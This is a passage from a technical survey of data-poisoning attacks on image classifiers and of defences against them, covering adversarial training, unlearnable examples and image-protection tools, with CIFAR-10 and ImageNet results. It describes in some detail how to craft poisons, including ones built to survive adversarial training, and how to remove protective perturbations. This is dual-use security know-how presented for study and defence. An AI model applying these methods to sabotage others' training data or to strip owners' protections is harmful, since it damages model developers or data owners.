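Farokhi (2020), in *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, had already used the idea of searching around the poisoned data for the clean distribution. A share β of the training examples comes from the attacker and the rest are clean. The attacker's examples may lie far from the clean ones, so Farokhi measures the average distance moved (the 1-Wasserstein distance) instead of the longest. If β is 5 per cent and the attacker's distribution is at a distance of 10 from the clean one, the mixture is at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 away from the clean distribution. Adding an allowance for sampling error gives a radius ρ such that, with high probability, the ball of radius ρ around the training set contains the clean distribution.

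Farokhi then replaces the search over distributions with a simple upper bound. Suppose that moving an example by a distance t changes the loss by at most L(θ) × t. Moving the whole distribution by an average of ρ then raises the expected loss by at most ρL(θ), so the learner can minimise

average loss on the poisoned data + ρL(θ).

For linear regression with absolute errors and fixed labels, L(θ) is the size of the weight vector. This is the same penalised problem that Bertsimas and Copenhaver derived for a budget on each row. (Farokhi's printed formula squares the norm, but the derivation gives it unsquared.)

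The bound covers any model whose loss changes at a limited rate, not just linear regression as Tao and colleagues say, although Farokhi tested only linear and logistic regression. Choosing ρ is a bigger problem because it depends on how far the poison lies from the clean data, which the defender doesn't know. The allowance for sampling error also shrinks very slowly as data is added in high dimensions. One of Farokhi's data sets has 11 measurements and a rating for each red wine, so halving the allowance for these 12 dimensions would take 2¹² = 4,096 times as much data.

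In the experiments, the regularised models predicted clean wine ratings better than ordinary regression when there was a lot of poison, but worse when there was none. The attacks replaced measurements with random numbers or changed ratings to 10, and did not search for the most damaging change. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the method would cope with a skilled attacker.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

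Tao and colleagues use a model to explain how a tiny perturbation can ruin a classifier and why adversarial training helps. Each label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature has mean y, and each of d weak features has mean ηy. Given y, the features are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

In an example with σ = 1, η = 0.01 and d = 40,000, the attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.02. A single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 50.4 per cent of the time, but together the weak features are more informative than the strong one.

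A linear classifier with weights w predicts the sign of wᵀx. If μ is the vector of feature means for the positive class, the classifier's accuracy is Φ(wᵀμ / ‖w‖), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

- **Clean training.** The best weights are proportional to the means, so w = (1, 0.01, …, 0.01). Then wᵀμ = 1 + 40,000 × 0.01² = 5 and ‖w‖ = √5, which gives an accuracy of Φ(2.24) = 98.7 per cent.
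- **Ordinary training on poisoned data.** The attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.02 against the label, so its mean becomes −0.01y. The best weights for these data are (1, −0.01, …, −0.01). On clean data wᵀμ = 1 − 4 = −3, and the accuracy is Φ(−3/√5) = Φ(−1.34) = 9.0 per cent.
- **Adversarial training on poisoned data.** The imaginary adversary can also shift each feature by 0.02, which is enough to turn a mean of −0.01y into 0.01y. A negative weight on a weak feature therefore does harm in the worst case, and a positive weight does harm even without an adversary. The best weight is zero. Only the strong feature is left, and the accuracy is Φ(1) = 84.1 per cent.

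These figures describe the best classifier for each distribution, so they leave out errors from estimating 40,001 weights on a finite sample.

The next table adds each classifier's accuracy on poisoned data, with and without a further attack of size 0.02.

| Classifier | Accuracy on poisoned data | On poisoned data under further attack | On clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on clean data | 9.0% | about 0% | 98.7% |
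| Ordinary, trained on poisoned data | 98.7% | 8.8% | 9.0% |
| Robust, trained on poisoned data | 84.1% | 83.6% | 84.1% |

The theorem guarantees that clean accuracy is at least as high as the accuracy under further attack. This bound is nearly tight for the two classifiers trained on poisoned data but extremely loose for the one trained on clean data, which is why adversarial training doesn't recover the best model. A defender who knows only the budget can infer only that the weak features' original means were somewhere between −0.03y and 0.01y. The defender can't tell from the poisoned data which sign was right, and so gives up the weak features altogether.

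Tao and colleagues also consider the opposite attack, which strengthens the weak features so that the learner relies on them too much. With the same numbers, the poisoned means are 0.03y. Ordinary training still reaches 98.4 per cent accuracy on clean data, and adversarial training brings this back to 98.7 per cent. The poisoned classifier does worst with about 1,100 weak features, and even then the attack lowers accuracy by less than 3 percentage points.

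### Six attacks on CIFAR-10

Real networks were much more vulnerable to helpful perturbations than this model suggests. Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. The attacker could change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The defender used the same limit in adversarial training. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test images; random guessing would score 10%.

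| Attack | Change to the training images | Standard training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 94.62 | 94.26 | 85.18 |
| L2C | Noise from a network trained on the bilevel problem | 15.76 | 17.10 | 82.84 |
| P1 | Noise that pushes a clean model towards a fixed wrong class | 15.70 | 17.32 | 84.18 |
| P2 | Noise that helps a clean model predict the right class | 61.35 | 63.36 | 86.74 |
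| P3 | As P1, with one pattern shared by each class | 9.40 | 10.52 | 86.37 |
| P4 | As P2, with one pattern shared by each class | 13.58 | 14.37 | 83.18 |
| P5 | One random pattern for each class | 10.12 | 27.56 | 84.57 |

L2C, the only earlier attack of the six, took more than five days to run. P5 did more damage in about six seconds and needed no trained model. Tao and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn simple patterns rather than the more complex features still present in the images. The best linear classifier in the model with normal distributions has no such tendency, which may be why strengthening the weak features hardly harmed it.

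Adding random noise during training barely helped against most of the attacks. The two-class model may explain why. Zero-mean noise leaves each weak feature's mean at −0.01y and hardly widens its spread, so the feature still looks useful. Adversarial training instead chooses each perturbation to oppose whatever the current model relies on.

Adversarial training recovered far more accuracy than the theorem guarantees. Under evasion attacks with this budget, the networks of Mądry and colleagues classified only 46 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. If the adversarial risk on poisoned images is similar, the theorem allows a clean error above 50 per cent, but the measured errors were 13 to 17 per cent. The theorem gives a reason to try the defence, but the evidence that it works well on images comes mostly from the experiments. Each figure in the table comes from a single training run,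 so the small differences in the last column may be due to chance.

Tao and colleagues also found that the defence improved accuracy on a two-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. They also found that it improved accuracy for a network that learned without human labels, by predicting how far an image had been rotated. The attacks had disrupted that kind of learning too.

### The cost in clean accuracy

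On clean CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 9.4 percentage points, from 94.62 to 85.18 per cent. In the model with normal distributions, the loss is 14.6 points, and it occurs whether or not anyone attacks. Adversarial training on the clean data also gives the weak features no weight, because the imaginary adversary could reverse them.

Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is. On the CIFAR-10 figures, if the data is either clean or poisoned with P3, adversarial training gives a higher average accuracy when the chance of an attack is above 11 per cent. For the much weaker P2, the threshold is 27 per cent. A defender with some trustworthy test images can do better by training both ways and keeping the model that is more accurate on those images.

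The choice of algorithm also affects how much accuracy is lost. FAT, a variant of adversarial training, reached 87.43 per cent accuracy on clean data and between 84.22 and 88.98 per cent on the six poisoned sets. Tao and colleagues also suggest adding clean images to the training set, which improved both ordinary and adversarial training in their tests on photographs of house numbers. They warn that adversarial training can widen differences in accuracy between groups.

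Even on poisoned data, adversarial training sometimes produces a less accurate model than ordinary training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, tested the defence on images from 100 ImageNet classes. When they poisoned the images with random patterns, as in P5, ordinary training reached 55 per cent accuracy and adversarial training reached only 44 per cent.

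### Choosing the budget

A defender rarely knows the attacker's budget. In the model with normal distributions, a defender who guesses too low may still do well. The attacker's budget of 0.02 leaves each weak feature with a mean of −0.01y, because the first half of the shift cancels the original correlation. A defender's budget of 0.01 therefore makes the best weight zero and restores 84 per cent accuracy, although the theorem no longer applies. Below that, accuracy falls quickly, to 57 per cent at a budget of 0.008 and 24 per cent at 0.005. A budget above 0.02 does no further harm until it approaches 1, where the adversary simulated in training can erase the strong feature too.

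Tao and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 when they limited the Euclidean length of each perturbation to 0.5. The best budget for the defender was about 0.4 against P3 and P4 and 0.25 against P1 and P2. P5 was the easiest to defend against, and a budget of about 0.1 was enough to undo much of its effect. A budget that was too large reduced accuracy slightly, but one that was too small left much of the damage in place.

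More recent attacks mostly come from work on unlearnable examples, images that their owners perturb so that nobody can train a good model on them without permission. The person running adversarial training may then be the one taking the data without consent. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such methods on CIFAR-10 with several budgets for the defender. The table shows four of them, all with a poisoning budget of 8/255. The paper's own method, MI-UE, gives images of the same class similar internal features in the network.

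| Training data | Standard training | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 6/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45% | 91.95% | 89.77% | 87.54% | 85.10% |
| TUE | 11.25% | 91.70% | 89.29% | 86.07% | 84.10% |
| EM | 24.17% | 52.81% | 84.29% | 85.42% | 84.57% |
| GUE | 12.04% | 17.66% | 71.21% | 86.54% | 84.37% |
| MI-UE | 9.95% | 17.39% | 31.79% | 45.55% | 70.56% |

Against TUE, a budget of 2/255 almost matches the accuracy on clean data and loses less than 3 points compared with ordinary clean training. The same budget fails against GUE, so a defender who doesn't know which method the owner used has to use a budget close to the full 8/255 and accept a loss of about 9 points.

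With the full budget, accuracy was between 82.7 and 86.0 per cent for eight of the ten methods, 75.72 per cent for ENTF and 70.56 per cent for MI-UE. These results are consistent with the theorem, which bounds the clean risk only by the adversarial risk, and the adversarial risk may be high. Some attackers deliberately exploit this. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* studies a related attack on the robustness that adversarial training is meant to provide.

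*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that adversarial training reached 74.5 per cent accuracy against another new method, 21.5 per cent below ordinary training on the original images. It concludes that the resulting model is largely unusable. However, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy even without poisoning, which probably accounts for part of the gap, and the comparison with ordinary training doesn't separate this loss from the effect of the poison.

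### Perturbations outside the ball

The theorem also requires the defender to choose the right kind of perturbation. Tao and colleagues illustrate this using images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a CIFAR-10 photograph in the bottom half. Every car appears under a 0 and every truck under a 1. A standard network scored 99.9 per cent on these images but only 49.1 per cent when the digits were random, so it had learned nothing useful about vehicles.

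Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training on these images, letting the adversary change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It failed, with only 51.6 per cent accuracy when the digits were random. Tao and colleagues raised this to 91.2 per cent by letting the adversary change the digit completely and leaving the photograph alone. This worked because they knew which half of the image contained the shortcut, which someone facing an unknown poison usually doesn't know.

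An attacker can also deliberately change images by more than the limit used in adversarial training. In *APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences on CIFAR-10, adversarial training restored accuracy to between 69.7 and 82.5 per cent against eight attacks. Against a ninth, which changes just one pixel by a large amount, accuracy reached only 14.95 per cent, about the same as with standard training. Saving the images as compressed JPEG files before training raised it to 78.48 per cent. Compression also beat adversarial training against five of the other eight attacks, and it takes much less computation.

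Wang and colleagues' attack, DUNE, combines two kinds of perturbation. The first is ordinary noise, limited to 8/255 per pixel. The second shifts the red, green and blue values of all images in a class by fixed amounts. This shift has no per-pixel limit, but is penalised for making the images look too different. One part of the penalty applies only when the typical change reaches about a tenth of the full brightness range, roughly three times 8/255.

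They tested simplified versions of the attack's two parts, noise and colour shifts, separately on ResNet-18. Adversarial training restored accuracy to 79 per cent against the noise but only 42 per cent against the colour shifts, and to 25 per cent against the full attack. JPEG compression did little better, at 29 per cent, because it mainly removes fine detail and leaves overall colour intact. The best of the seven defences they tried, which uses an image-generating model to remove noise, reached 57 per cent.

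The results were worse on the 100 ImageNet classes, where Wang and colleagues used 200 images per class.

| Attack | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 2.8% | 44.0% |
| LSP (blocks of colour) | 19.4% | 43.3% |
| REM (designed to resist adversarial training) | 20.9% | 31.7% |
| DUNE | 6.8% | 15.0% |

The defence still recovers a lot of accuracy against the first two attacks on these larger images, but the resulting classifier is much weaker than the one for CIFAR-10.

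Comparisons between research groups need some care, because differences in training set-up can evidently matter as much as differences between attacks. For adversarial training against EM on CIFAR-10 with the same network, Zhu and colleagues report 84.6 per cent, Qin and colleagues 82.5 and Wang and colleagues 69.7. For the one-pixel attack, Qin and colleagues report 15 per cent and Wang and colleagues 40.

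Replacing the ball with a set of image transformations can cover more kinds of perturbation. In *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) first train a network on the poisoned images so that it learns the shortcut. They then search for combinations of up to 18 operations, such as shearing, blurring and removing colour, that raise this network's loss most while keeping the picture recognisable. Finally, they train a new network on transformed images. During the first phase of this training, they try several of the combinations on each image and use the one with the highest loss, so the method still trains against a worst case.

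This restored accuracy against EM to 80.0 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent when they chose the operations at random. Against two other attacks, on which they had not run the search, random choice did better. Dang and colleagues conclude that the search had specialised in the shortcuts it was trained on. Zhu and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both obtained higher accuracy against EM with ordinary adversarial training.

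## Poisons that are hard to fit and poisons that are easy to fit

Two of the attacks that Tao and colleagues tested perturb training images in opposite ways. P1 changes each image so that a clean model assigns it to a wrong class, while P2 makes the right class easier to predict. Both lowered accuracy on clean images. The max-min problem does not fit P2 well, because it assumes that the poisoner always wants a high training loss.

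Two attacks show the same contrast. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, perturb training images to raise a model's loss, while Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, perturb them to lower it. Neither attack changes any labels, and on CIFAR-10 both change each colour value by at most 8/255.

### Raising the loss of a fixed model

Fowl and colleagues want a high clean risk, but they replace the bilevel problem with a much easier one. They train one network on clean data, freeze its parameters θ*, and choose the perturbations δᵢ by solving

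max over δ of Σ ℓ(θ*; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).

This is an evasion attack on the frozen network. It takes 250 gradient steps per image, using the same kind of search as the inner loop of adversarial training. Adversarial training recomputes the perturbations as the network changes, but here they stay fixed. The victim trains a new network from scratch on the perturbed images with their original labels. The poisoner needs clean data for the frozen network but doesn't need to know the victim's architecture or training settings.

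In a class-targeted version, the poisoner pairs every class with a different wrong class and alters each image to lower the frozen network's loss for that wrong label. For example, the poisoner might alter every image of a hen to make the network more likely to label it "ostrich". The table shows the accuracy of a newly trained ResNet-18 on clean images. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would score 0.1 per cent.

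| Perturbation | Budget | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.56% | 66.56% |
| Untargeted | 4/255 | 40.14% | 45.07% |
| Class-targeted | 4/255 | 23.79% | 3.57% |
| Untargeted | 8/255 | 6.25% | 36.63% |
| Class-targeted | 8/255 | 7.25% | 1.45% |

Random noise left the CIFAR-10 accuracy at 90.52 per cent, so the direction of the perturbation matters far more than its size.

### Lowering the loss during training

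Huang and colleagues start from the observation that a network learns by correcting its errors. If an image already has a loss near zero, it produces almost no gradient, and the network has little reason to study it. They therefore look for perturbations that solve

min over δ of [ min over θ of Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ].

On CIFAR-10, the algorithm alternates between the two minimisations.

1. Train a source network for ten gradient steps on the images with their current perturbations.
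2. Adjust every image's perturbation with 20 gradient steps that lower the network's loss, keeping each colour value within 8/255 of the original.
3. Repeat until the network misclassifies fewer than 1 per cent of the perturbed images.

A new ResNet-18 trained on the result scored 19.93 per cent on clean images, down from 94.77. A second version, which uses one perturbation for each class, reduced accuracy to 16.42 per cent. On 100 ImageNet classes, with a budget of 16/255, the first version reduced accuracy to 12.20 per cent and the second to 2.70.

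Two minimisations give the same value in either order, so this problem has no duality gap. It also has a useless solution, because a network flexible enough to fit the clean images perfectly reaches zero loss with no perturbation. This is probably why Huang and colleagues specify that the source network should train only briefly between updates to the noise. A half-trained network still makes errors, and the quickest way to remove them is to add a simple pattern that reveals the label. P2, which instead helps a fully trained clean model, was much weaker.

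### Low training loss with high clean risk

Fowl and colleagues' poison is hard to fit only for the frozen network. They found that a new ResNet-18 trained on it classified 99.99 per cent of the poisoned training images correctly, but only 6.16 per cent of the same images without the perturbations. Both attacks therefore end with a low training loss and a high clean risk, although one began by raising a loss and the other by lowering it.

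Also, in the regression with four copies of one point, the poison that the learner could fit perfectly ruined the model, while the poison it could not fit did not change the correct model.

The max-min problem therefore describes attackers who benefit from a high training loss, such as one who wants to slow down a learned index. It describes attacks on flexible networks poorly, because these networks can usually fit the perturbed images whatever the attacker does.

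An evasion attack makes a good poison because the new network learns to associate features of one class with the label of another. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog and adds features that the frozen network associates with cats, so that the frozen network classifies it as a cat. The photograph keeps the label "dog", so the new network learns that these features mean "dog" and then mislabels real cats. Fowl and colleagues confirmed that their poisoned networks confused the same pairs of classes that the attack had linked. When they instead trained on the labels that the frozen network assigned to the perturbed images, so that the dog with cat features became a "cat", accuracy on clean images rose from 6.25 to 75.69 per cent. A victim can't use this as a defence without the frozen network, which only someone with clean data can train.

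This account may also explain why class-targeting helps so much on ImageNet. Fowl and colleagues suspect that untargeted attacks push images from many classes towards a few. If hens, geese and swans all acquire ostrich features, a new network can't use those features to distinguish the three classes and has to learn from the rest of the image. When each class has its own target, the added features identify the label. With only ten classes and the full budget, the untargeted attack already worked as well as the class-targeted one.

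Huang and colleagues had also tried loss-raising noise, using 20 gradient steps, and found that it hardly affected training when each image had its own perturbation. Fowl and colleagues later succeeded with 250 steps, and *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) attributes their success to the extra steps. However, Fowl and colleagues also simulated data augmentation (random alterations such as crops) while making the noise, so the number of steps may not be the whole explanation.

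### Evidence for shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, such as the handwritten digits above the cars and trucks in the experiment by Tao and colleagues. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that both kinds of poison work by adding shortcuts too faint for people to see.

They removed the images and trained a linear classifier on the perturbations alone. It predicted the labels with 100 per cent accuracy for the noise of Huang and colleagues and for class-targeted adversarial examples, and with 91.5 per cent accuracy for untargeted ones. A linear classifier reached only 49.9 per cent on the clean images, so the perturbations were much easier to classify.

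This shows only that the shortcut is available, so Yu and colleagues also built one from scratch. For each class, they drew random points around a different corner of a high-dimensional cube, turned each point into a pattern of coloured squares and added it faintly to an image with that label. Generating the patterns doesn't require the images and takes under three seconds, compared with about an hour for either 2021 attack on their hardware. The patterns reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.54 per cent. Patterns without the squares lost their effect once the learner cropped and flipped the images.

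Liu and colleagues made perturbations using only a linear classifier, which took about 40 seconds and reduced the poisoned network's accuracy to 12.77 per cent. When they added perturbations from the training set to unrelated clean test images, the network predicted the perturbation's label 96.36 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that the network relied largely on the perturbation rather than the image.

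### Where the shortcut account falls short

In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) found that autoregressive noise is an effective poison even though it is not linearly separable. Each value in the noise depends on its neighbours according to a rule that differs between classes. A linear classifier predicted the labels of these perturbations with only 39.58 per cent accuracy, lower than its accuracy on the clean images, yet the poison reduced a network's accuracy to 13.77 per cent. A small convolutional network can separate the patterns, so a shortcut has to be simple for the network that will use it, but it need not be linear.

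Second, they tested whether a poisoned network had learned anything useful. They retrained only its last layer, using 5,000 clean images. If the earlier layers had learned nothing useful, the network should score close to the 35.97 per cent that an untrained network scored after the same retraining.

| Poison used to train the earlier layers | Accuracy after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 35.97% |
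| Huang and colleagues, one perturbation per class | 34.09% |
| Huang and colleagues, one perturbation per image | 39.56% |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.73% |
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 66.79% |
| Fowl and colleagues | 69.99% |

The two 2021 attacks gave different results on this test. The network trained on loss-lowering noise had learned almost no useful features. The network trained on loss-raising noise had learned real visual features but attached them to the wrong labels, which is consistent with its below-chance accuracy on clean images. With random class patterns, the network learned useful features in the first passes through the data, but these decayed as it came to rely on the noise.

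Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, found a similar division by measuring how much small changes to a layer's parameters could alter the training loss. This sensitivity stayed low during training with most of the poisons they studied, but not with the one from Fowl and colleagues, which they therefore class as a conventional poisoning attack.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that a low test accuracy doesn't prove the images are protected. Their test is more useful for diagnosis than for getting round the protection, because the figures come from the best point in each training run, and someone who has 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images can do better by ignoring the poisoned ones. Fowl and colleagues reached 82.30 per cent by training an ordinary network on that many clean images.

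### Poisoning as data protection

Both 2021 papers present their poisons as a way to stop others from training on data without permission. A person could poison photographs before posting them, or a social media company could poison every image it displays. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey, describes the same aim for image generators. The protection succeeds there if a model trained on the protected pictures produces poor or misdirected results.

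The accuracies near 10 or 20 per cent come from training sets in which every image is protected. When Huang and colleagues protected 80 per cent of CIFAR-10, the network reached 86.85 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.30 per cent when trained on the unprotected 20 per cent alone, so the protected images contributed little but didn't stop the network from learning from the others.

Liu and colleagues offer an explanation that assumes the gradient of the loss on the protected images is perpendicular to the gradient g on the clean ones. If a share α of the training images is protected, a small training step of size η then lowers the clean loss by about η(1 − α)‖g‖². The protected images slow this progress but never reverse it. Some poisons may break this assumption. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* reports 91.16 per cent accuracy after training on the clean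 half of a data set alone, and 69.68 per cent after adding a protected half.

Someone who wants to hide only their own face may not care how the model performs on other people. Huang and colleagues protected all the training photographs of 50 people in a set of 10,575. The resulting classifier recognised 16 per cent of new photographs of those 50, compared with 86 per cent for everyone else. Fowl and colleagues reduced recognition of the protected people to 8 per cent. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell to nearly zero on fully protected classes and was largely unaffected on the others.

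Face verification is harder to prevent because a system can learn from other people's faces how to judge whether two photographs show the same person. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the model still verified the 50 protected people well. Its accuracy fell close to chance only when the researchers protected the whole training set.

### Whether the protection lasts

Adversarial training undoes most of the damage from both 2021 attacks, so *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduced noise designed to remain effective against it. Defences that need less computation can also work. Liu and colleagues processed the CIFAR-10 images before training and obtained these accuracies on clean test images.

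| Processing | Clean training data | Huang and colleagues | Fowl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 91.45% | 24.82% | 19.11% |
| Conversion to greyscale | 88.84% | 89.15% | 19.38% |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 87.87% | 55.12% | 78.69% |
| JPEG compression, quality 10 | 83.90% | 80.94% | 83.14% |

Removing colour defeats one poison completely and barely affects the other. Heavy compression defeats both, but accuracy is about 8 to 11 percentage points lower than with ordinary training on clean data. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found a more targeted method that works when all images in a class share one perturbation. They train a linear classifier on the protected images and remove the directions it relies on. This raised accuracy from 14.49 to 89.98 per cent against the shared noise of Huang and colleagues, but only from 7.96 to 14.74 per cent against the poison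 of Fowl and colleagues.

The early tests also used networks that started with random parameters, but many developers start with one already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, show how much pretraining weakens the protection. With the noise of Huang and colleagues, a network trained from scratch reached 18.47 per cent accuracy, but one whose first two blocks of layers were pretrained and kept frozen reached 64.93 per cent. With autoregressive noise, freezing the first two blocks gave 79.27 per cent, while freezing the last two gave only 12.41. They attribute this to early layers trained on natural images, which respond to natural patterns and filter out much of the artificial noise.

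Protective noise can be adapted to work against pretrained networks. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) train the noise on a pretrained network so that adding one class's noise to images of other classes makes the network assign them to that class. The noise must therefore override what the network learned in pretraining. A pretrained ResNet-18 reached 14.40 per cent accuracy after training on these images, compared with 61.82 per cent for those of Huang and colleagues and 84.10 per cent for clean ones. The heaviest JPEG compression still raised the accuracy to 68.08 per cent.

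Protected images may also remain useful for other tasks. Ye and colleagues trained a network on several tasks at once, including dividing a scene into regions and estimating depth, and found that existing protections had little effect. A pattern that indicates an image's class doesn't help the network find the edge of a table, so the network still has to learn from the content of the scene.

*From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) describes two tools for artists. Glaze disguises the style that a model learns from a picture, and Nightshade corrupts the link between a concept and its appearance. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), a system called LightShed can detect and remove protections of both kinds. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports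 that general-purpose image models can make another tool, Mist, ineffective.

Timing favours the person who collects the images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that the owner cannot change a picture that others have already copied, so its protection has to withstand every method invented later. Liu and colleagues accept that models will always find some way to learn from images that still look normal. They count the protection as a practical success if it takes seconds to add and forces the collector to use adversarial training, which needs a lot of compute. But in their own tests, JPEG compression at quality 10, which needs very little compute, raised accuracy on their protected images to 76.71 per cent.

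## Poisons designed to survive adversarial training

Fowl, Huang and their colleagues designed their poisons to work against ordinary training, and adversarial training undoes most of the damage. If the defender's budget is at least as large as the poisoner's, a theorem guarantees that a model's clean risk is at most its adversarial risk on the poisoned data. An attacker who expects adversarial training can still use a larger budget than the defender, damage something other than clean risk, or raise the adversarial risk so high that the bound is no longer useful. Researchers have tried all three. Unless noted otherwise, their experiments train ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and let the poisoner change each colour value by up to 8/255.

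### A larger budget than the defender's

Fu, He and colleagues, in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, start from the loss-lowering noise of Huang and colleagues. That noise gives each protected image a low loss, but adversarial training searches the neighbourhood of the image and finds versions with a high loss, from which the network can learn. Fu and colleagues therefore look for noise that keeps the loss low across the neighbourhood:

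min over θ of Σ min over δᵢ of [ max over δ′ᵢ of ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ + δ′ᵢ, yᵢ) ].

Here δᵢ is the owner's noise, and δ′ᵢ is the perturbation the owner expects the defender to add during training. Each has its own budget. The algorithm trains a source network and follows these steps for each batch of images.

1. Apply several random transformations, of the kind used in data augmentation, to the images with their current noise.
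2. Perturb each transformed copy to raise the network's loss, within the budget expected of the defender.
3. Adjust the noise to lower the average of these raised losses, and repeat from the first step a fixed number of times.
4. Update the network on a transformed and perturbed version of the batch.

The transformations were essential. When Fu and colleagues designed noise for a defender's budget of 2/255, a defender using that budget reached 25.41 per cent accuracy. Without the transformations, the defender reached 91.69 per cent.

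The table gives accuracy on clean test images for several defenders.

| Defender's budget | Clean data | Huang and colleagues | Fu and colleagues, designed for 2/255 | Fu and colleagues, designed for 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66% | 13.20% | 20.60% | 27.09% |
| 1/255 | 93.74% | 22.08% | 22.60% | 28.21% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 25.41% | 30.69% |
| 3/255 | 90.90% | 87.71% | 46.18% | 35.80% |
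| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 75.14% | 48.16% |

Even in the last row, the defender has only half the poisoner's budget, so the theorem doesn't apply. Fu and colleagues need the poisoner to have the larger budget because a defender with at least as much could choose δ′ᵢ = −δᵢ and restore the clean image, as in the theorem's proof.

The protection also depends on how many images carry the noise. When Fu and colleagues protected 80 per cent of the training set, a defender with a budget of 2/255 gained nothing from the protected images, reaching 82.98 per cent accuracy with them and 83.37 per cent without. With a budget of 4/255, adding the same images to the training data raised accuracy from 79.41 to 88.09 per cent. The noise also failed against DenseNet-121, one of the five architectures they tried. At 4/255, that network reached 81.48 per cent accuracy on fully protected data, compared with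 83.27 per cent on clean data.

### Better clean accuracy and worse robustness

Tao and colleagues re-examined their own defence in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022). Most people who train adversarially want a model that resists evasion attacks, but earlier work on poisoning had hardly checked whether the defended models did. The new attack aims to raise the adversarial risk on clean data, a risk the theorem does not bound when the two budgets are equal.

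The attack strengthens features that predict the label but are easy to reverse. In the model with one strong feature and 40,000 weak ones, a poisoner with a budget of 0.02 shifts every feature towards the correct label, so the means change from y and 0.01y to 1.02y and 0.03y. An adversarially trained learner with the same budget assumes that each feature will be shifted 0.02 away from the correct label, which returns the means to y and 0.01y. It therefore learns the same classifier as ordinary training on clean data. Adversarial training has only cancelled the poison, so it has not prepared the classifier for an attack at test time.

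| Training data | Training budget | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy under a test-time attack of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.02 | 84.1% | 83.6% |
| Poisoned | 0.02 | 98.7% | 8.8% |
| Poisoned | 0.025 | 98.3% | 23.4% |
| Poisoned | 0.03 | 84.1% | 83.6% |

In the second row, the adversarial risk on the poisoned data and the clean risk are both 1.3 per cent, so the theorem's bound is exact. A defender who looked only at clean accuracy would think the poison had helped.

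For images, Tao and colleagues adversarially train a network for ten passes through the data with a small budget of 2/255. They then freeze it and take 100 gradient steps on each image to lower the network's loss on the correct label. They call the result a hypocritical perturbation. Their earlier paper's P2 attack was almost the same but used an ordinarily trained network. The new network's slight robustness directs the noise towards features that survive small perturbations, and adversarial training is less likely to discard those features.

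The next table shows the effect on victims who train with a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy is accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard collection of evasion attacks, with the same budget.

| Data set | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned | Clean accuracy, poisoned | Robust accuracy, unpoisoned | Robust accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.17% | 88.07% | 46.99% | 35.44% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 93.95% | 96.06% | 50.50% | 35.43% |
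| CIFAR-100 | 56.15% | 62.22% | 24.30% | 18.74% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34% | 55.92% | 18.54% | 12.53% |

Clean accuracy rises and robust accuracy falls on all four, as in the model with normal distributions, though the fall is far smaller.

Tao and colleagues also tested whether the poisoned network relied on fragile features. They assigned each training image a random new label and perturbed the image slightly until the poisoned network predicted that label. The images now looked mislabelled to a human, so a second network trained on them could learn only from features too subtle for people to notice. It still classified 56.77 per cent of clean test images correctly. When they built the data set with a network trained on clean images instead, the figure was 27.46 per cent. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the two data sets differ only in which network guided the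 perturbations.

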